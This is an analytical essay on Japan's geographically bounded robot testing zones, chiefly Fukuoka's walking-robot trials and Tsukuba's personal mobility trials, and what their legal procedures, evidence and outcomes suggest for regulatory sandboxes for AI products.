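# What geographically bounded robot testing zones reveal about AI sandboxes

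## What is a robot testing zone, and how does it differ from an AI sandbox?

A robot testing zone is a bounded area where people may test robots under rules that do not apply outside it. Japan opened the first one in November 2003, when the Cabinet Office approved a zone in Fukuoka, and others followed in Gifu, Osaka, Kanagawa and Tsukuba. Regulators now run AI sandboxes, which look similar but are for software, and in which a company tests an AI product under an authority's supervision. How much these regulators can learn from the robot trials depends on what the zones were for and how they worked.

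Robot testing zones were created so that developers could test unfinished robots on the street, which traffic law in most countries made no provision for. Developers need these trials because a laboratory poorly reproduces the steps, bumpy surfaces and pedestrians that a street robot has to cope with. *Intersection of “Tokku” Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (Weng, Sugahara and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from 2003, when a laboratory at Waseda University wanted to walk its two-legged robot WL-16RII on public roads. The police could not allow it because nobody had written traffic rules for walking robots.

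### The two legal obstacles

One obstacle was the road-use permit. Under Article 77 of Japan's Road Traffic Act, anyone who wants to use a road in a way that could significantly affect general traffic needs permission from the chief of the local police station. Each prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees its police, lists the uses that need a permit. Robot trials need one because the machines' technical safety is not yet established, according to *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて*, a National Police Agency (2026) briefing on trials of pavement robots. The chief must grant the permit if a trial meets the conditions in the article, for instance that it poses no real risk of obstructing traffic.

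In 2003 the commissions' lists did not mention robots. The first special measure for robots directed the commissions to add them. This made robot trials subject to a permit, but it was still a form of deregulation because a police chief can approve a listed use. The measure also directed the police to consider the nature of the experiment, the robot's abilities and the surrounding traffic. For trials on pavements, Weng and colleagues list further factors, including the robot's size, weight and speed, the injury it could cause in a collision, and the applicant's plan for preventing collisions.

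The other obstacle was the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which sets safety standards for vehicles. A road-use permit does not make a machine a lawful vehicle. In April 2004 the Tokyo Summary Court fined the Japanese distributor of the Segway, a self-balancing device ridden standing up, 500,000 yen because the machine had neither a vehicle inspection certificate nor compulsory insurance. The Segway is a personal mobility robot, a small powered device that a person rides. Both Acts still kept such robots off public roads in 2015, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *搭乗型移動支援ロボットの公道走行に関する規制の特例制度が創設されます* (2015), which announced a new way to get an exemption.

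Some robots faced only one of these obstacles. The National Police Agency (2021) noted in *特定自動配送ロボット等の公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可基準*, its permit criteria for delivery robots, that a robot meeting the standard for powered wheelchairs does not count as a road transport vehicle. Such a robot needed only the permit, whereas a Segway needed relief from two Acts administered by two authorities.

### How a special zone works

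A special zone, or *tokku*, is an area of Japan where the central government has agreed to relax a named national rule under certain conditions. Japan created these zones so that one place could try a reform that had stalled nationally, not specifically to test robots. The Act on Special Zones for Structural Reform, passed in 2002, covers kindergartens, farmland, ports, nursing homes and much else.

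The procedure starts with a proposal, which Wakao's study of the scheme, *特区制度における規制改革の課題と展望*, separates from the later approval step. A local government or a company suggests a rule to relax, and the Cabinet Secretariat then negotiates with the responsible ministry on the proposer's behalf. If the ministry agrees, the relaxed rule enters a numbered catalogue that any local government can use.

Each catalogue entry names the existing rule, its replacement, and the ministry's conditions for consenting. Most of the early entries in the Cabinet's draft Basic Policy, *構造改革特別区域基本方針（案）* (2003), carry no conditions. An exception is the entry on petrochemical complexes, which let operators depart from the fixed rules on site layout if experimental data or published literature showed that their alternative was equally safe. This condition is close to what an engineer would want from a testing scheme,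 and the ministries wanted the evidence before they granted the exemption.

A local government then picks entries from the catalogue and applies for a zone, which can cover part of a town, a whole prefecture or several separate patches. The Prime Minister approves the plan if it fits the Basic Policy, is expected to have suitable economic and social effects, and is likely to run smoothly. None of these three general criteria concerns what a trial will measure, though applicants had to quantify the effects on output and jobs where they could. The ministry must consent when the plan meets the published conditions, must give specific reasons if it refuses, and may not add conditions later by circular. The number of zones is not capped, and the Prime Minister may withdraw approval from a plan that no longer meets the standards, according to the *Outline of the Law on the Special Zones for Structural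 Reform* (2002), which comes from the government's Headquarters for the Promotion of Special Zones for Structural Reform.

After some time an expert committee evaluates the relaxed rule. The 2003 draft allowed three results: the government could extend the rule to the whole country, keep it for areas with the relevant local character, or abolish or correct it. By March 2016 the Cabinet's amended Basic Policy, *構造改革特別区域基本方針*, had split these into five, with separate headings for widening, correcting and abolishing a measure. Nationwide extension, the decision to apply a zone's relaxed rule across Japan, is the default. It follows in any of these cases, unless the measure is essentially a local one or needs further testing in a widened form:

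- the committee finds no harm;
- harm occurred, but revised conditions would prevent it and need no further trial in a zone;
- the harm is fairly small and the benefit of extension far larger.

The ministries bear the burden of proving that nationwide extension would do harm, while the committee investigates the benefits itself. This is a sensible way to overcome official caution about a rule on nursery-school meals, one of the measures due for extension in April 2027. But it is a weak test for a machine that might injure someone once in many thousands of kilometres, because a short trial would probably not reveal the danger, and a ministry would then have no evidence of it.

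The evidence can also be thin. The Headquarters' committee papers of June 2026 cover two measures due for their first evaluation. One concerns college transfers, and the education ministry planned to check it for harm by emailing a questionnaire. The other concerns company ownership of farmland and had only one approved zone. Neither measure involves robots, but robot measures go through the same procedure.

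### The schemes that came later

Japan added four more routes, and the unit of exemption shrank from an area to a company and then to one project.

- **Comprehensive special zones (2011)** combined relaxed rules with tax breaks and financial support for strategic regional projects.
- **National strategic special zones (2013)** are areas that the national government itself selects for the sake of growth; the Japan Economic Foundation describes them as a laboratory for reforming "bedrock" regulations.
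- **Company-level exemptions (2014)** let a firm request relief from a rule, and the ministers in charge of its industry and of the rule decide together.
- **The project-based regulatory sandbox (2018)** lets the government approve a single trial with a fixed period and a fixed group of participants, wherever it takes place.

In 2015 the ministry expected the company-level route to allow trials of personal mobility robots in built-up districts with narrow streets, where no zone had hosted such trials. Zones are still in use, however. In July 2026 the Prime Minister told a minister to speed up work on an "AI agriculture" zone, after Hokkaido showed interest in allowing self-driving tractors on public roads.

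### Bounded trials that are easy to confuse

A special zone relaxes the law within an area, whereas under a permit scheme the police approve individual trials on ordinary roads under existing law. Japan has had both for robots since January 2006, when the National Police Agency made the robot permit available throughout the country, so a street trial after that date may not have needed a zone. For example, the Tsukuba Challenge, an outdoor contest for autonomous robots, began in 2007 under the national permit rules, four years before Tsukuba gained its own zone. Permit schemes can also take earlier results into account, as the National Police Agency did in its 2021 criteria, which shortened parts of the review for robots with a record in public trials.

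In June 2014 the University of Michigan announced a purpose-built site for testing self-driving cars, a mock town centre outside Ann Arbor. Weng and colleagues call it similar to a special zone, but members of the public don't walk there. As a result, nobody has to relax a traffic law, but researchers can't learn how an unprepared pedestrian reacts.

The word "sandbox" is similarly confusing because it has two meanings. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a product, sometimes under relaxed rules, as provided for in the European Union's AI Act. Engineers also use "sandbox" for a closed computer system in which they can run software safely, which is more clearly called an "isolated test environment". Software in an isolated test environment should reach nobody, whereas a product in a regulatory sandbox may serve real customers. The isolated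 test environment is therefore comparable to the Michigan site, not to a street in Fukuoka.

| Arrangement | What forms the boundary | Legal position | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special zone | An approved area | One or more named rules relaxed | Residents and passers-by |
| Permit on ordinary roads | The terms of a police permit | Ordinary law, including the permit | Other road users |
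| Purpose-built test site | A fence | Mostly outside public-road law | Staff and test drivers |
| Regulatory sandbox | Terms agreed with a regulator | Supervised, sometimes with rules relaxed | Customers and anyone else the product affects |
| Isolated test environment | Technical limits on a computer system | Ordinary law | Nobody outside, unless the limits fail |

### Why an AI agent is a harder case

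A street robot can strike only people near it, so a police chief who knows its route and schedule can roughly predict who is in danger. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or money with little human direction. With an email account and a means of payment, an agent can affect people in many countries from one server, and its operator can run a thousand copies at once. Restricting where the server is located therefore does little to limit whom the agent can affect.

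The boundary of a robot testing zone served several functions at once. It limited who could be harmed, and it marked where the relaxed rule applied and which police station was in charge. It also kept the robot within reach of a safety attendant, who accompanies a trial to warn people or step in. For a software agent, each of these functions needs its own solution. It is therefore useful to compare zones and AI sandboxes function by function, because a regulator who copies only the outward form of a zone may leave some functions unfulfilled.

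### What would count as a result

A zone could be worth having for three kinds of result: safety knowledge, technical standards and legal change. A zone can produce one without the others. Under the Japanese procedure, for example, a rule can go nationwide because no ministry proved harm, which changes the law without adding much safety knowledge. The Cabinet's 2003 draft aimed to spread successful reforms across the country and revive local economies. Safety research was not among its aims, so it would be unfair to call its absence a broken promise, but the absence still matters to anyone who wants to use the zones as a model.

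Safety knowledge means findings about how a system fails, or how often, that hold beyond the trial itself. For example, researchers who tried a Segway and a remotely operated wheelchair on public roads in Kansai Science City in November 2005 found that buildings could block the radio link, a problem that a laboratory test might easily have missed. Crediting a zone with safety knowledge requires a record of what happened and of the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as kilometres travelled or tasks completed. It also requires some reason to expect transfer of evidence, meaning that results from the trial will hold under other conditions. For instance, a robot's good behaviour at walking pace beside an attendant is little evidence of how it behaves alone.

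Technical standards are published requirements or test methods that other developers can apply. Committees draft them over years with input from many countries, so a standard appearing after a zone opened does not prove that the zone influenced it. Better evidence would be drafters citing data from the zone, or the standard including a test method that engineers developed there.

Legal change means a new statute, regulation or official criterion that applies outside the zone. A decision that cites the trial results is strong evidence that the zone mattered. A national rule that repeats a zone's conditions shows where the wording came from, but is weaker evidence of why the government adopted it. The check has to be strict because Japan could also relax rules without a zone. When the government reviewed its first round of proposals in 2002, ministries agreed to carry out some of them nationwide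 at once, and the Cabinet's draft provided a separate list for such reforms. A reform that follows a zone trial may still result more from industry lobbying or a law abroad, and usually only the documents behind the decision can show which mattered most.

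## What did Japan's first robot zone in Fukuoka test and change?

The Fukuoka zone made a legal difference for a little over two years. The Cabinet Office approved it on 28 November 2003, and on 23 January 2006 the National Police Agency issued a circular that opened the zone's permit procedure to robot trials in every prefecture. Engineers from Waseda University walked two-legged robots around Fukuoka City from July 2004 until 2007, so the best-documented trials took place both before and after the circular.

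### An industrial plan with some safety in it

Fukuoka Prefecture, Kitakyushu and Fukuoka City applied jointly, and the zone covered the whole of both cities. Their plan for the zone (2003) deals mostly with industry. Kitakyushu had robot makers and engineering firms, Fukuoka City had about 110 IT companies in one district, and the applicants wanted the two cities to develop robots together. In June 2003 they set up the Robotics Industry Development Council, a group of companies, universities and public agencies that later managed the zone. The applicants also offered researchers practical help, such as empty shops where they could store and charge robots.

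The applicants wanted robots to walk on pavements and cope with steps in shopping streets, public squares and hospitals with a moderate number of people around. They expected the findings to help later with safety standards, robot registration and compensation schemes. But the plan does not specify what each trial should record, and none of its ten-year targets concerns safety.

### What the police could now permit

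The Japanese government listed the relaxation as measure 103, whose title referred to accepting road use for robot walking experiments on pavements. Anyone running such an experiment inside the zone could apply under the measure from the day of approval.

This was a small legal step. In its response to the early zone proposals, the National Police Agency described it as a clarification of which road uses can receive a permit. The agency may not have needed a zone for this, since in the same response it agreed to ease permits for street events and car races nationwide.

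For a pavement trial, a police chief had to consider factors including the robot's size, weight and speed, and the applicant's precautions. These factors matter in combination. For example, a slow robot weighing 50 kilograms may do little harm if it bumps into someone, but much more if it falls on them.

As Weng and colleagues describe it, the measure set no numerical limits for any of these factors, so much depended on the local station's judgement. The agency later set numerical thresholds for some of them. Under criteria from 2023, summarised in the National Police Agency's 2026 briefing, a robot longer than 120 centimetres, wider than 70 centimetres or capable of more than 6 kilometres an hour may operate only where pavement width and pedestrian numbers meet set conditions.

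The robot also had to obey traffic rules as far as it could. On a road without a clear pavement, it had to follow the rules for ordinary vehicles, even though it walked on two legs.

### Waseda's walking robots

Atsuo Takanishi's laboratory at Waseda brought two robots to Fukuoka. WL-16RII consisted of legs and a waist, stood about 1.2 metres tall and weighed 52 kilograms including its battery. Users could build their own upper body for it, and the engineers had in mind a walking wheelchair that could climb stairs. WABIAN-2R was a full humanoid that stood 1.5 metres tall and weighed 60 kilograms. The engineers wanted it to work alongside people and simulate human movement for research.

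The first series of trials ran from 7 July to 21 December 2004. Weng and colleagues call it the world's first practical testing of two-legged robots on public roads. WL-16RII's trials took place in the city centre, at the entrance and stairs of the Hakata Riverain shopping mall, a zebra crossing and path in the Kawabata shopping street, the steps of a shrine, and a bridge. At the mall it climbed steps carrying a person.

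In 2007 the team took WABIAN-2R to the paving around the TNC television building, to test a method of adapting its footfall to uneven ground. The nine test conditions were:

- bumpy, uneven tiles tilted 2 degrees sideways;
- smooth tiles tilted 3 degrees sideways;
- smooth tiles sloping down by 3 degrees, down by 5 degrees, and up by 5 degrees;
- a bumpy surface with no stated slope;
- bumpy tiles sloping down by 2 to 5 degrees;
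- smooth tiles with no stated slope, twice.

The robot fell on the bumpy tiles that sloped down by 2 to 5 degrees. A 5-degree slope drops only about 9 centimetres per metre, about the same as a steep wheelchair ramp.

Such a mild slope was hard for the robot because the engineers computed its gait in advance from a model of the robot. They aimed to keep the zero-moment point, the spot on the ground where the forces tending to tip the robot cancel out, under the supporting foot. Their program calculated an approximate waist motion, then repeated the calculation until the motion was precise enough. As the robot walked, a stability controller used sensor readings to correct its balance and soften each landing. If the real ground differed from the model, the foot landed with a jolt that the controller had to absorb.

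The engineers learned from the fall that the controller could not always make up for a gait planned in advance. No planner knows the height of every tile on a pavement, and passers-by may push the robot. Weng and colleagues call this kind of hazard "open-texture risk". The street already had tiles that were both sloping and bumpy. An engineer could have laid similar tiles in a laboratory, but would first have had to think of that combination.

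The finding is narrow, however. Weng and colleagues also tested smooth slopes of 5 degrees and a bumpy surface, and they report a fall only where bumps and slope came together. That suggests the combination was the problem, but they do not give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell whether falls were rare or frequent under those conditions.

### Who would have been liable?

Weng and colleagues mention no injury from the fall, but they ask who would have had to pay for one. The controller had combined the planned gait with sensor readings and produced a result its designers did not expect. Lawyers could describe this behaviour as a function of the product, which would make the fall a malfunction and the manufacturer liable, or as a decision by the robot. Since a robot cannot bear liability, Weng and colleagues consider treating it like a pet, whose owner is responsible for what it does.

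Treating the robot as a product raised the question of how much a manufacturer must tell its customers before responsibility passes to them, which nobody had settled. Makers of factory robots follow a three-step method: they design out hazards, add safeguards, and inform users about the remaining risk. The first two steps deal with most of the risk in a factory because the engineers know the surroundings. On a street they don't, so safety depends more on what users are told.

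The pet comparison seems strained for WABIAN-2R. Its controller used sensor readings to correct the robot's balance, much as anti-lock brakes respond to a slipping wheel, and few people would say that brakes make decisions. The comparison might suit a robot that chose its own route or learned from experience.

The more practical problem is proving what caused an accident. If WL-16RII had fallen while carrying its passenger up the steps of the mall, an investigator would have had to determine whether the cause was a faulty controller, an operator's mistake or a sudden movement by the passenger. Weng and colleagues propose a "black box" that records both the robot's operation and its surroundings. The police later asked for a similar record, though nothing in their briefing links the request to Fukuoka. Under the 2023 criteria, an operator must respond to an accident by suspending the trial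 and the use of any other robot that might have the same defect, and must preserve the operating records. The operator must also be able to pay compensation, for instance through insurance.

### Three claims for robot zones

Weng and colleagues argue from this experience that robot zones in general ensure machine safety, protect developers from lawsuits and ease ethical disputes. Yueh-Hsuan Weng is a legal scholar, but the other three authors are roboticists who had co-written Waseda's 2005 report on the Fukuoka trials. The Council and Fukuoka City Hall also gave them unpublished data. Because of these ties, their praise of the zone needs independent support. The ties are no reason to doubt their account of the fall, which reflects badly on their own robot.

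The safety claim is the best supported if "ensure" is softened to "help with". The authors argue that safeguards and user information matter more for street robots than for factory robots, and that engineers can develop these only in a partly open setting. Repeated trials there also expose errors in the engineers' models. The fall fits this argument well. But a fault must also be fixed once it is found, and the authors describe no later trial in which a corrected robot crossed the same tiles.

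The claim about lawsuits is weaker. A manufacturer that can prove its product safe, typically by meeting international standards, may escape product liability. Street robots face hazards that the standards for factory robots do not cover, so Weng and colleagues see the zone as a "protective shield" during development. But measure 103 changed only the permit rules. As they describe it, it would not stop an injured pedestrian from suing, and their discussion of the fall assumes that somebody would be liable. They also acknowledge that finding a suitable insurance policy for street trials had been an open question in Japan since the Fukuoka zone began. A zone may well lead to fewer lawsuits by reducing accidents, because it keeps unfinished robots away from most people and lets engineers find faults before a product goes on sale, but it does not protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit once an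 accident happens.

Fukuoka offers almost no evidence on ethical disputes. The Waseda trials that Weng and colleagues describe there tested walking. They imagine isolated areas where lawmakers could watch how people treat humanlike robots, including sex robots, before deciding how to regulate them. Their example of such an observation comes from a public square in Italy, where young people were extremely curious about the robots and quite often aggressive towards them when unsupervised. The Fukuoka zone's organisers also wanted to increase public enthusiasm for robots, an awkward starting point for a neutral study of people's objections. Weng and colleagues also worry that someone could misuse a zone for behaviour society would not accept elsewhere.

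### Targets and results

The applicants expected about ten experiments in the first year. Over roughly ten years they aimed for:

- 250 experiments, leading to 50 robots in practical use;
- 100 companies founded or drawn into the robot industry;
- 1,900 jobs and 45 billion yen in additional shipments (Weng and colleagues give 450 billion, ten times the figure in the plan);
- 100 academic papers, 50 patent applications and 10 new research sites.

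The experiments went faster than planned. Wakamatsu (2006), in *Fukuoka's robot zone breeding ground for innovation*, counted 65 street experiments in Fukuoka City and 21 in Kitakyushu by June 2006. Together, that was about a third of the ten-year target in a quarter of the time. Weng and colleagues, using City Hall records, count only 22 road-use permits since the zone opened. Both figures can be right if one permit covered several experiments, or if City Hall counted only permits from its own area. The number of experiments is a rough measure of how much testing took place, since an experiment could last an afternoon or half a year.

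It is harder to judge whether the zone met its economic targets. Weng and colleagues based their summary of its outcomes on the Council's unpublished statistics, so outsiders cannot check how the Council decided that the zone had created a job or a product. It would also be hard to separate the zone's effect from that of other developments at the time. For example, Yaskawa Electric, one of the world's largest makers of industrial robots, was already based in Kitakyushu and opened a new factory there in January 2006.

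Commercial products raise the same problem. Tmsuk, a Kitakyushu company, tested a shopping robot and other robots on public roads in the zone. By 2006 it was selling a small robot called Roborior in department stores for about 300,000 yen. Roborior watches for intruders while its owner is out. Wakamatsu does not link it to the street trials, and an indoor robot had no obvious need for them.

Patents were also rising for reasons that had little to do with Fukuoka. Weng and colleagues searched Japanese records for patents on two-legged robots and related technology, and found 144 from 1996 to 2000 and 689 from 2001 to 2005. Sony and Honda held half of the later patents.

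### Gifu and Kansai

Other regions adopted the same measure but did much less with it. Gifu Prefecture had it from May 2004 but held its first outdoor trial, at a technology park, only in April 2005. In Kansai, the measure took effect in 2005, and the Segway and wheelchair trials that November revealed the radio problem. Researchers from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology also needed an exemption from radio certification to use the 5-gigahertz band in those trials, so police permission alone may not be enough for a remotely controlled robot.

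According to Wakamatsu, researchers had run only one or two street experiments in the zones outside Fukuoka and Kitakyushu by June 2006. The legal relaxation was the same in every zone, so it cannot explain Fukuoka's lead. The Council, the storage space and the local robot companies probably mattered more.

### The circular of January 2006

The police extended the measure to the whole country less than two years after the first street trials of February 2004. The Headquarters for the Promotion of Special Zones for Structural Reform recorded the extension as complete, with the same content and requirements as in the zones. The same record shows that a measure giving foreign researchers longer visas needed extra safeguards and a bill in parliament. The robot measure needed only a circular because it affected only police practice and the prefectures' lists.

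The zone clearly led to legal change, but the role of safety evidence is much less clear. Weng and colleagues write that the government recognised the need for a national rule through extensive testing. Nearly all of that testing had taken place in two cities, and WABIAN-2R's fall came only afterwards. In its circular, the agency told police to consider traffic restrictions during trials because the robots' safety and capability were still unproven. After two years of trials, the police had probably learned more about handling applications than about how often robots fail.

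The circular made it legal to test a robot anywhere in Japan with a permit for each trial, but it did not allow companies to run robots as an everyday service. Under the 2023 criteria, a permit still covers only trials aimed at practical use and normally lasts no more than six months.

### Walking robots after the circular

The national procedure did not settle matters even for walking robots, the machines that had prompted it. In 2025 researchers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology invited companies to run robots on the streets of Odaiba, in Tokyo. They received entries for 16 wheeled robots and 6 four-legged ones. The minutes of a government working group (April 2026) contain their account of what followed:

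1. The local police station thought that an ordinary road-use permit would do.
2. The Metropolitan Police could not tell which class of vehicle a four-legged robot belonged to.
3. The regional transport bureau replied that the robot was not a vehicle, and asked the organisers to propose a class.
4. They proposed treating it like a small remotely controlled vehicle with legs in place of wheels, and the bureau said that it could not decide without a precedent.
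5. The Metropolitan Police then refused a permit unless barriers separated the robots from pedestrians.

The organisers went ahead with only the wheeled robots. No rule banned the four-legged ones, as one of the researchers told the working group, but no official could work out how to approve them.

The police had reasons for caution. Before a 2024 trial of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, at an airport in Aichi, they found that its manual assumed use in areas closed to the public, and the organisers kept it behind cones and ropes. But such barriers remove much of the reason for a street trial. The Odaiba researchers said their robots could already walk reliably, and they needed to see how the machines behaved when people came close or crossed their path. At the meeting the police agreed to work on criteria for walking robots, and said a robot could be tested among pedestrians once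 separated trials had shown it was safe.

Kitakyushu, one of the zone's founders, has also found the permit system too restrictive. In its February 2015 proposal for a new robot zone, it asked the government to loosen the permit criteria. Its May 2026 proposal would let developers test humanoid and animal-shaped robots on public roads without a road-use permit.

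## Why did years of accident-free trials in Tsukuba not settle the rules?

Since 2011 the city of Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, has been trying to settle whether personal mobility robots may use the pavement at 10 kilometres an hour. Riders have done so in trials, with a safety attendant nearby, and by August 2025 they had covered about 30,000 kilometres without an accident. The trials changed the rules for later trials, but in May 2026 the city was still working towards giving residents the right to ride at that speed alone and without a permit.

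Police caution is part of the reason. But the trials also took place under easier conditions than those the city later asked for, and nobody had agreed beforehand which results would be good enough.

The speed matters because Japanese traffic law treats a small powered vehicle as a pedestrian only if it cannot exceed 6 kilometres an hour, roughly the pace of a brisk walk. According to the National Police Agency's *時速６kmを超える搭乗型移動支援ロボットの歩道通行について* (2025), a machine that can reach 10 kilometres an hour is classed as a moped and must use the carriageway. To use the pavement, it needs a road-use permit and, like any Segway, usually needs the vehicle standards relaxed.

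### The trials of 2011 to 2014

The government approved Tsukuba's zone in March 2011, under the same Act as Fukuoka's. Each trial needed a road-use permit, relaxed vehicle standards and an attendant. Riders had to keep to designated routes, such as paths at least 3 metres wide shared by pedestrians and cyclists.

Tsukuba has plenty of room for robot trials. The government planned it as a science city, and the Urban Renaissance Agency counts about 48 kilometres of pedestrian decks there. These broad walkways link the station, the shops and the university.

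The city and its partners used Segways for crime-prevention patrols, sightseeing tours and commuting. Developers also rode other robots, some of which steered themselves. Staff watched every trial for accidents and near misses, and asked passers-by what they thought of robots on the pavement. The city's summary of February 2015 gives these results for June 2011 to September 2014:

- 1,654 riders covered 12,793 kilometres on 498 days (the rider total may count some people more than once);
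- there were no accidents, no notable near misses and no notable machine faults;
- at least about 75% of the pedestrians surveyed were favourable to robots on the pavement;
- riders needed only simple training to operate the machines.

An average trial day therefore came to about 26 kilometres, which a single machine could cover in just over two and a half hours at full speed. How much safety a record of this size can demonstrate is a statistical question, but the city's record also has gaps. For example, the summary does not define a "notable" near miss, so the result depends on what the observers thought worth reporting.

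The city concluded that robots and pedestrians could share the pavement as long as trained riders showed good manners, such as slowing down near people. This makes the results harder to use as evidence about speed. If riders slowed down for people, most of their riding at 10 kilometres an hour was probably on empty stretches. The summary doesn't break down the distance by speed or by how busy the path was, so it doesn't show how often anyone passed a pedestrian at that speed.

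Tsuruga (2016), in *Practical Experiments of Personal Mobility Robots*, also concluded that people could operate the robots safely among pedestrians and bicycles, and that most pedestrians accepted them. He and his colleagues had run the trials and obtained the legal exemptions for them, so the report is not independent.

Testing later slowed. Riders covered nearly 13,000 kilometres in a little over three years, but took almost eleven more years to add roughly another 17,000.

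### What the government extended in 2015

On 26 March 2015 the committee that evaluates special zones reported that it had found no harm from the Tsukuba measure, and proposed extending it nationwide. The transport ministry's *搭乗型移動支援ロボットに係る特例措置（保安基準等第67条関係）* (2015) lists eight ordinances, notices and procedures that the ministry had to amend or create. As part of these changes, the ministry defined a new class of vehicle, designed to support human walking and for use only on pavements and similar paths. It planned to bring the changes into force on 10 July.

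The extension allowed trials outside the zone "with the same content and requirements" as those inside it. A company in Osaka could now apply to run the kind of trial Tsukuba had run, with a permit and an attendant. Tsukuba had asked for much more in its February summary. It proposed treating the robots as pedestrians, like electric wheelchairs, so that people could ride them anywhere at any time.

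The narrower extension was reasonable given the evidence. The committee had found no harm from attended trials on wide paths, so the government allowed trials of that kind everywhere. The government would have needed different evidence to drop the requirement for an attendant or the limits on routes.

Some of the evidence might have come from built-up districts with narrow streets, under the company-level exemption that the economy ministry announced in April 2015 after a private company asked for it. But when the city and the police argued about narrow streets six years later, nobody at the hearing cited a result from such a district.

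In 2020 the National Police Agency published permit criteria for trials of ridden robots. An agency official later said that it had taken Tsukuba's results into account, which makes these criteria the clearest case of the trials influencing a national rule. The main requirements are:

- The pavement must be about 3 metres wide or more, with about 2 metres left free outside the trial area.
- In the busiest hour, no more than 120 pedestrians and bicycles may pass per metre of width. On a 3-metre path that is six a minute.
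- The trial must avoid times when many small children are likely to be about, and must take place in daylight unless the robot has suitable lights.
- Attendants must stand where collisions are possible or stay close to each robot.
- The organisers must have tested the robot's safety and stability off the road.
- Riders need a driving licence, training and enough experience with the machine.

Police may depart from these criteria in designated special areas, depending on the trial, so the wording of the criteria probably did not stop Tsukuba from dropping the attendant. The police first had to accept that doing so was safe.

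### The 2021 hearing on pavement width

By 2021 Tsukuba was applying to become a "super city", a type of national strategic special zone in which the government relaxes several rules at once to enable new digital services. A government working group, made up mainly of economists and lawyers, questions ministries about such proposals. It raised Tsukuba's proposal with the police on 30 September.

The police accepted the trial results for the places where the trials took place. According to the minutes of the 2021 hearing, the police agency's head of traffic planning saw no problem with continuing at 10 kilometres an hour on the broad pavements near Tsukuba station, but could not necessarily agree to the same speed on narrow streets. He pointed out that pedestrians include children, older people and people with disabilities, and suggested using permits to test new conditions and widen the permitted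 range step by step.

The official had good reason to doubt that the trial results would carry over to narrower pavements. On a path 3 metres wide, a rider can keep well clear of a pedestrian. The official said that the other pavements are only 2 metres across, where a rider has to pass close by and has less room to swerve. Another 10,000 kilometres on the decks would not show how often such close passes go wrong.

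But the objection does not rule out a new rule for wide pavements. Masayuki Nakagawa, an economist on the panel, argued that special zones exist for this kind of local rule. The official agreed that such a rule was possible under certain conditions and wanted the local police station to set them. The panel's chair, Tatsuo Hatta, asked the agency for objective criteria instead.

The official also asked why the city needed a zone for something it could already do with permits. The mayor, Tatsuo Igarashi, replied that persuading the police case by case was very hard. After first riding a Segway on the pavement, the city had needed ten years to get permission to use the carriageway. When it wanted to test a wide two-seater on the deck by the station, the prefectural police had told it to get a special zone first.

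In November 2021 the council that oversees national strategic zones decided to consider an exemption for super cities. Based on the trial record, the exemption would let riders there use the pavement without getting a permit from the police chief each time. The trials might well have settled the rules at this point if the city had kept to the kind of riding it had already tested.

### From guided tours to shared vehicles

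The agency began work on an exemption for guided tours. Its head of traffic planning told the working group on 26 September 2022 that the trials had confirmed a certain level of safety for the tours. But the city now wanted a sharing service, in which people would pick up a vehicle and ride it on their own. The police treated this as a new proposal, and the government missed its target of finishing the review by that summer.

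| | Trials up to then | Service the city wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 10 km/h | About 10 km/h |
| Riders | Trained, with a driving licence | Members of the public, without a licence |
| Supervision | An attendant nearby | Automatic warnings, and bans for serious violations |
| Place | Designated wide paths | A service area without designated routes |
| Permission | A permit for trials | No individual permit |

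Only the speed stayed the same. The police fairly argued that trials with attendants could not show how people would ride without them. According to the minutes of the 2022 hearing, they also said they took the long record seriously and did not intend to ask for another ten years of trials.

In the debate that followed, the police saw the attendants' most important job as calling out when a rider was about to hit someone, and stepping in if necessary. Attendants had also taught people to ride the machine and checked that they could manage it, which somebody would still have to do in a sharing service.

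The city's officials answered that attendants could hardly step in, because grabbing a moving vehicle might cause a new accident. Instead, attendants warned riders about hazards such as blind corners. By then the police had allowed attendants to ride Segways too, and the city argued that anyone fit to ride as an attendant was fit to ride alone. Takane Hori, a lawyer on the panel, thought an app could teach new users and test what they knew. She also noted that electric scooter trials did not always require attendants.

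The city was probably right that attendants seldom stopped a machine by force. They could still matter, because a well-timed shout may prevent a collision, and a trial in which shouting works will have no accidents to report. It would have been useful to know how often attendants called out and what would probably have happened if they had not, but nobody gave such a count at the 2022 or 2025 hearing. The city had been running attended trials for over a decade by then and could easily have logged this from the start.

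Takafumi Ochiai, another lawyer on the panel, compared the robots with bicycles, which can reach about 20 kilometres an hour and have no attendants. He thought it too strict to demand that beacons and warnings match a human attendant exactly. It is hard to justify stricter rules for the slower machine when the risks are similar. But the comparison doesn't show that riding a robot at 10 kilometres an hour is safe, since bicycles on pavements may themselves be too dangerous.

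Another panel member, Motohiro Asonuma, wanted the police to state their conditions first, instead of waiting for the city's proposals. The police agreed that they could not reject proposals without explaining what they required. They said they were not insisting on a human attendant if something else worked equally well.

### A machine to replace the attendant

The city and the University of Tsukuba spent the next two years working on an automatic substitute, which the city calls a "digital attendant". It controls the vehicle's speed in two ways.

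One uses satellite positioning. The vehicle limits itself to 6 kilometres an hour when it enters a crowded or narrow place that operators have marked on a map.

The other uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The vehicle automatically slows from 10 to 6 if the sensor detects a person or obstacle within a strip 7 metres long and 2 metres wide in front of it. It automatically stops if someone is within a smaller strip, 3 metres long and 1 metre wide.

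The team tested both on closed ground, with government funding. The satellite limit worked as intended. For the lidar tests, a pedestrian approached the moving vehicle from different directions, and neither the rider nor the pedestrian was supposed to take evasive action. The city's paper for the August 2025 hearing gives these results:

| Pedestrian's approach | Starting distance ahead of the vehicle | Result |
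|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Not stated | Stopped in time |
| Diagonally | 7, 6 and 5 metres | Stopped in time |
| Crossing from the side | 5 and 4 metres | Stopped in time |
| Crossing from the side | 3 metres | Collision |

The city does not give the number of runs, and some of its results include simulation. According to the city, the vehicle could not avoid a person who came in from the side or diagonally less than about 4 metres away. The police put this distance at 3.4 metres for a person coming from the side. At the hearing, Hori asked whether the police figure came from a test or from theory, since the police had written that a collision would occur "in theory". She got no clear answer.

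The collision occurs because the strip that triggers a stop extends only half a metre to each side of the vehicle's centre line, so a person walking in from the side enters it late. The police asked whether the city could widen the area in which the vehicle reacts or shorten the delay between detection and braking.

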